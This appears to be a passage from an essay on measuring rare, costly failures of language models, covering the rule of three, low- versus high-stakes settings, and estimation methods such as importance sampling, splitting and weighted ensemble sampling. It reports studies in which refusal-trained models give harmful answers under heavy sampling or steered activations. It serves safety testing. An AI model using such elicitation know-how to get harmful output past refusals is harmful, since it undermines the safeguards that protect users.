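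Suppose a model fails once in a million outputs and each failure costs a billion dollars.

| Measure | Loss per output |
|---|---|
| Typical case (median) | $0 |
| Average case | $1,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $100,000 |
| Worst case | $1 billion |

A test of 1,000 outputs would miss the failure 99.9% of the time and report an average loss of zero. If it did catch one, it would report a million dollars per output or more. No test of that size can give a figure near the true average. (The chain of refitted Gaussians had a similar gap, with a mean variance that stayed at 1 while the median shrank.)

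Typical behaviour does limit the average if the tester also knows how rare and how costly the exceptions are. If all but a share δ of outputs lose at most ℓ, and none loses more than B, then

expected loss ≤ ℓ + δB.

If typical outputs cause no loss and one output in a million causes a loss of $1 billion, the average loss is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹, or $1,000 per output. The average also limits the worst case, but the limit gets looser as outputs get rarer. If losses are never negative and average μ, an output with probability p can't cause a loss greater than μ/p. With an average loss of $1,000, that limit is $1 billion for a one-in-a-million output and $1 quadrillion for a one-in-a-trillion output.

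### A good average with a weak group

An average can also look good while a whole group of cases goes badly. If a model is right on 98% of the common cases, which make up 95% of the total, and on 50% of the rest, its average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%.

An average accuracy of 95.6% could also come from a model that is equally accurate on everything, or from one that is always wrong on 4.4% of cases and right on the rest. Someone whose requests all belong to the rare group can expect an accuracy of 50%.

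A developer who tunes for the average has little reason to fix poor accuracy on rare cases. If 95% of cases are common, raising accuracy on them from 98% to 99% adds 0.95 points to the average. Accuracy on the rare cases would have to rise from 50% to 69% to add as much. Reporting the worst group's accuracy alongside the average exposes the problem, provided the tester has separated out that group.

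### What a clean test proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6.

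If a model produces a thousand outputs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%. If each failure costs a billion dollars, the expected loss could still be as high as $3 million per output. Lowering that limit to $1,000 would require three million outputs without a failure, and a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time.

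The rule fails, or needs adjusting, in several common situations:

- **The trials depend on one another.** Suppose the 1,000 outputs are 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and whether the model fails depends only on the prompt. The tester has ten trials, and the limit is 26%.
- **Use differs from the test.** Suppose the model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 10,000 test cases but one in 100 real ones. The test comes out clean about 90% of the time, and the 0.3% limit is then below the true rate of 1%.
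- **Someone searches for failures.** Suppose a program draws 256 outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If failures score highest, the program returns one whenever the batch contains any, and the 0.3% limit rises to 54%. A skilled attacker may not need random draws at all.
- **The checker misses failures.** If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- **The developer tries again until a version passes.** A version that fails at a rate of 3/n passes 5% of the time, so among 20 such versions there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

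### Erdil and Fernandez on rare disasters

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's comparison of human values with human faces soon after she published it. Erdil accepted that networks can learn complicated functions, such as faces. But he argued that if a generator made one hideous face in a quadrillion, nobody would lose anything and the developer could fix it. A guarantee about average behaviour would not limit the damage if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

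Fernandez was less troubled by rare mistakes. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at 60% or 70%, perhaps higher, because he expected such a system to pursue a goal that people would hate. By comparison, he thought a system that went wrong one time in a million would be very good news. Erdil answered that people would use many systems for many decisions, so something would eventually go wrong.

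The total risk depends on what the "one in a million" refers to. If it is the chance that a system ever causes a catastrophe, 100 systems carry a total risk of about one in 10,000. If it is the chance per decision, and the systems make three million decisions in total, the risk is 95%. Fernandez sometimes talked about running a superintelligence and sometimes about its individual actions, so the two men may have disagreed less than it seemed.

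Erdil's point about many decisions concerns the average. A guarantee on the expected loss in real use would limit the average damage by definition, but training normally offers only a low error rate on data like the training data, as judged by whatever scored the outputs. An error rate limits the expected loss only if the cost of an error is also limited. Without that limit, no rate above zero is low enough, since one failure in a quadrillion at a cost of 10¹⁸ dollars averages $1,000 per output. Taken literally, this would rule out human decision-makers too, because their failure rate isn't zero either. A more usable standard is a failure rate no higher than the expected loss people will accept divided by the cost of a failure.

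His other points concern the worst case. He would not let a powerful optimiser act on the face generator's learned model of a face, which is close to Soares's objection. He also said that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, handles artificial positions badly because they did not come up in training, an example of distribution shift. Another of his AlphaGo examples belongs to neither group. The program makes pointless moves when it is far ahead, because its training rewarded only winning. This is typical behaviour, and a fault only for someone who wants to learn good moves from the program.

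Erdil mentioned a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tried to stop a language model from writing story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a failure with a search tool, from 13 minutes to 26. The worst cases had become harder to find, though people could still find them. A test on ordinary text would have missed this improvement, because performance there did not change.

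The two men agreed that people are much worse at judging plans than faces, which makes all three measures harder to estimate. Fernandez concluded that the main obstacle is now extracting the information a model has about its own plans, rather than the complexity of human values.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Erdil credited the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) wanted to study how to find a good training objective without also having to make a model reliable in every situation. He therefore proposed working on cases where no small number of decisions matters much. In these cases, only average performance over a long period matters, and the developer can keep checking decisions and retraining the model on its mistakes.

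Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day, a new kind of failure affects one in 1,000 of them, and the developer needs a week to notice and correct it. The model will fail about 70 times before the fix. If each failure costs $5, the total of $350 is a reasonable price for learning about the fault, but if each costs a billion dollars, even the first is unacceptable.

Developers also have to correct many different rare faults. If a model has a thousand such faults, each affecting one output in a million, it fails about once in every thousand outputs. Even if the developer fixes each fault perfectly after it first appears, users will see about a thousand failures in all.

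People usually answer worries about rare errors by saying that most uses are low-stakes. Erdil conceded this point, noting that someone who gets a bad picture from an image generator has lost little and can try another prompt. A business can also lower the stakes by limiting what the model may do. If a person has to approve every refund above $100, and the model wrongly issues one refund in 1,000, the errors cost at most ten cents per request on average. The limit makes B much smaller without making the model more accurate. This approach works when people can cap or reverse an action and will notice if it was wrong. It does not help with published instructions for a weapon, which nobody can take back.

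### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too serious to wait for but too rare to find by sampling. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure affecting one reply in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 100,000 replies would miss it about 90% of the time.

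In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study what they call low-probability estimation. They point out that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One solution is importance sampling. The tester draws from a different distribution q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change:

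Pr(failure under p) = average under q of [p(x)/q(x) if x is a failure, otherwise 0].

Suppose failures have a probability of one in a million under p and 10% under q, and every failure has the same weight, p/q = 10⁻⁵. A thousand draws from q give about 100 failures, so the estimated failure probability under p is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Sampling directly from p would take about 100 million draws to reach the same precision.

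A typical estimate can be too low if q misses some kinds of failure. If half of the failure probability belongs to a kind that q almost never produces, the estimate will nearly always be about half the true value. The average estimate is still correct, because that kind gets an enormous weight on the very rare occasions when it is sampled.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would have a particular token as its top prediction when given random sequences of tokens. The models had one to four layers. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

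The importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Quadratic logit decomposition instead records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method estimates the token's probability as the share of these that would produce it. The search methods did best overall, but quadratic logit decomposition also beat plain sampling.

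Search can't work when the inputs that trigger an output are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the results as random.

Their scores included a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without it. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper added a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one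 in a million. At each step, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies slightly.

Splitting gave less biased but more scattered estimates, and whether it was the best method depended on the cost of each kind of error. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4 (lower is better). Under scoring rules like this, the recombination method scored best because its estimates tended to be too high. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting scored best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. A tester should therefore decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

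### Rare harmful answers from larger models

Those experiments used random inputs and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) kept the request fixed and studied whole answers. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

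Counts like these are sensitive to mistakes by the program that judges the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would seem to have produced a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake much less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, then reweighted its answers by how probable they were under the original model. This matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But their reference figures came from 10,000 answers per request, so they could do little to check the method on rarer behaviour. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift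 a request's rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate in real use.

Liu and colleagues instead sample only from the original model. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many texts together and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to lead to a failure. Suppose 95 of 100 texts look ordinary and five look risky, and each has a weight of 0.01. The program randomly discards some ordinary texts and copies risky ones until it has 50 of each. It then gives each ordinary text a weight of 0.019 and each risky one 0.001, so each group's total weight is unchanged. If ten of the risky texts and none of the ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

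The estimate is right on average however the program sorts the texts, but bad sorting makes it noisier. In a test on toxic stories from a very small model, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while the versions that sorted at random or by toxicity alone were less efficient. Even with the best version, the spread between runs was about 1.6 times the rate itself, so a single run could be badly wrong. Testers can reuse the samples if they later broaden the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues did this, the better versions of their method had errors of 1% to 2%, whereas methods that had steered the model towards the original failure underestimated the new rate by about 60%.

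### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A developer also needs to know how likely the worst of the many requests that users send after release is to produce a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this from a small set of test requests. They measured the probability of a harmful output for each request, then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of requests. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

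For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be 10^−4.5 among 10,000 requests and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and the Claude models they used are several generations old. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests,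 and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

To allow for such a shift, Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. If every input is at least 1/K as likely in the test as in use, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the test. With K = 1,000, showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses requires measuring a test failure rate of one in a billion, and for long conversations K could be vastly larger. Existing estimates reach one in a billion only for single tokens from models with up to four layers. For whole harmful answers from larger models, Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only down to about one in 10,000.
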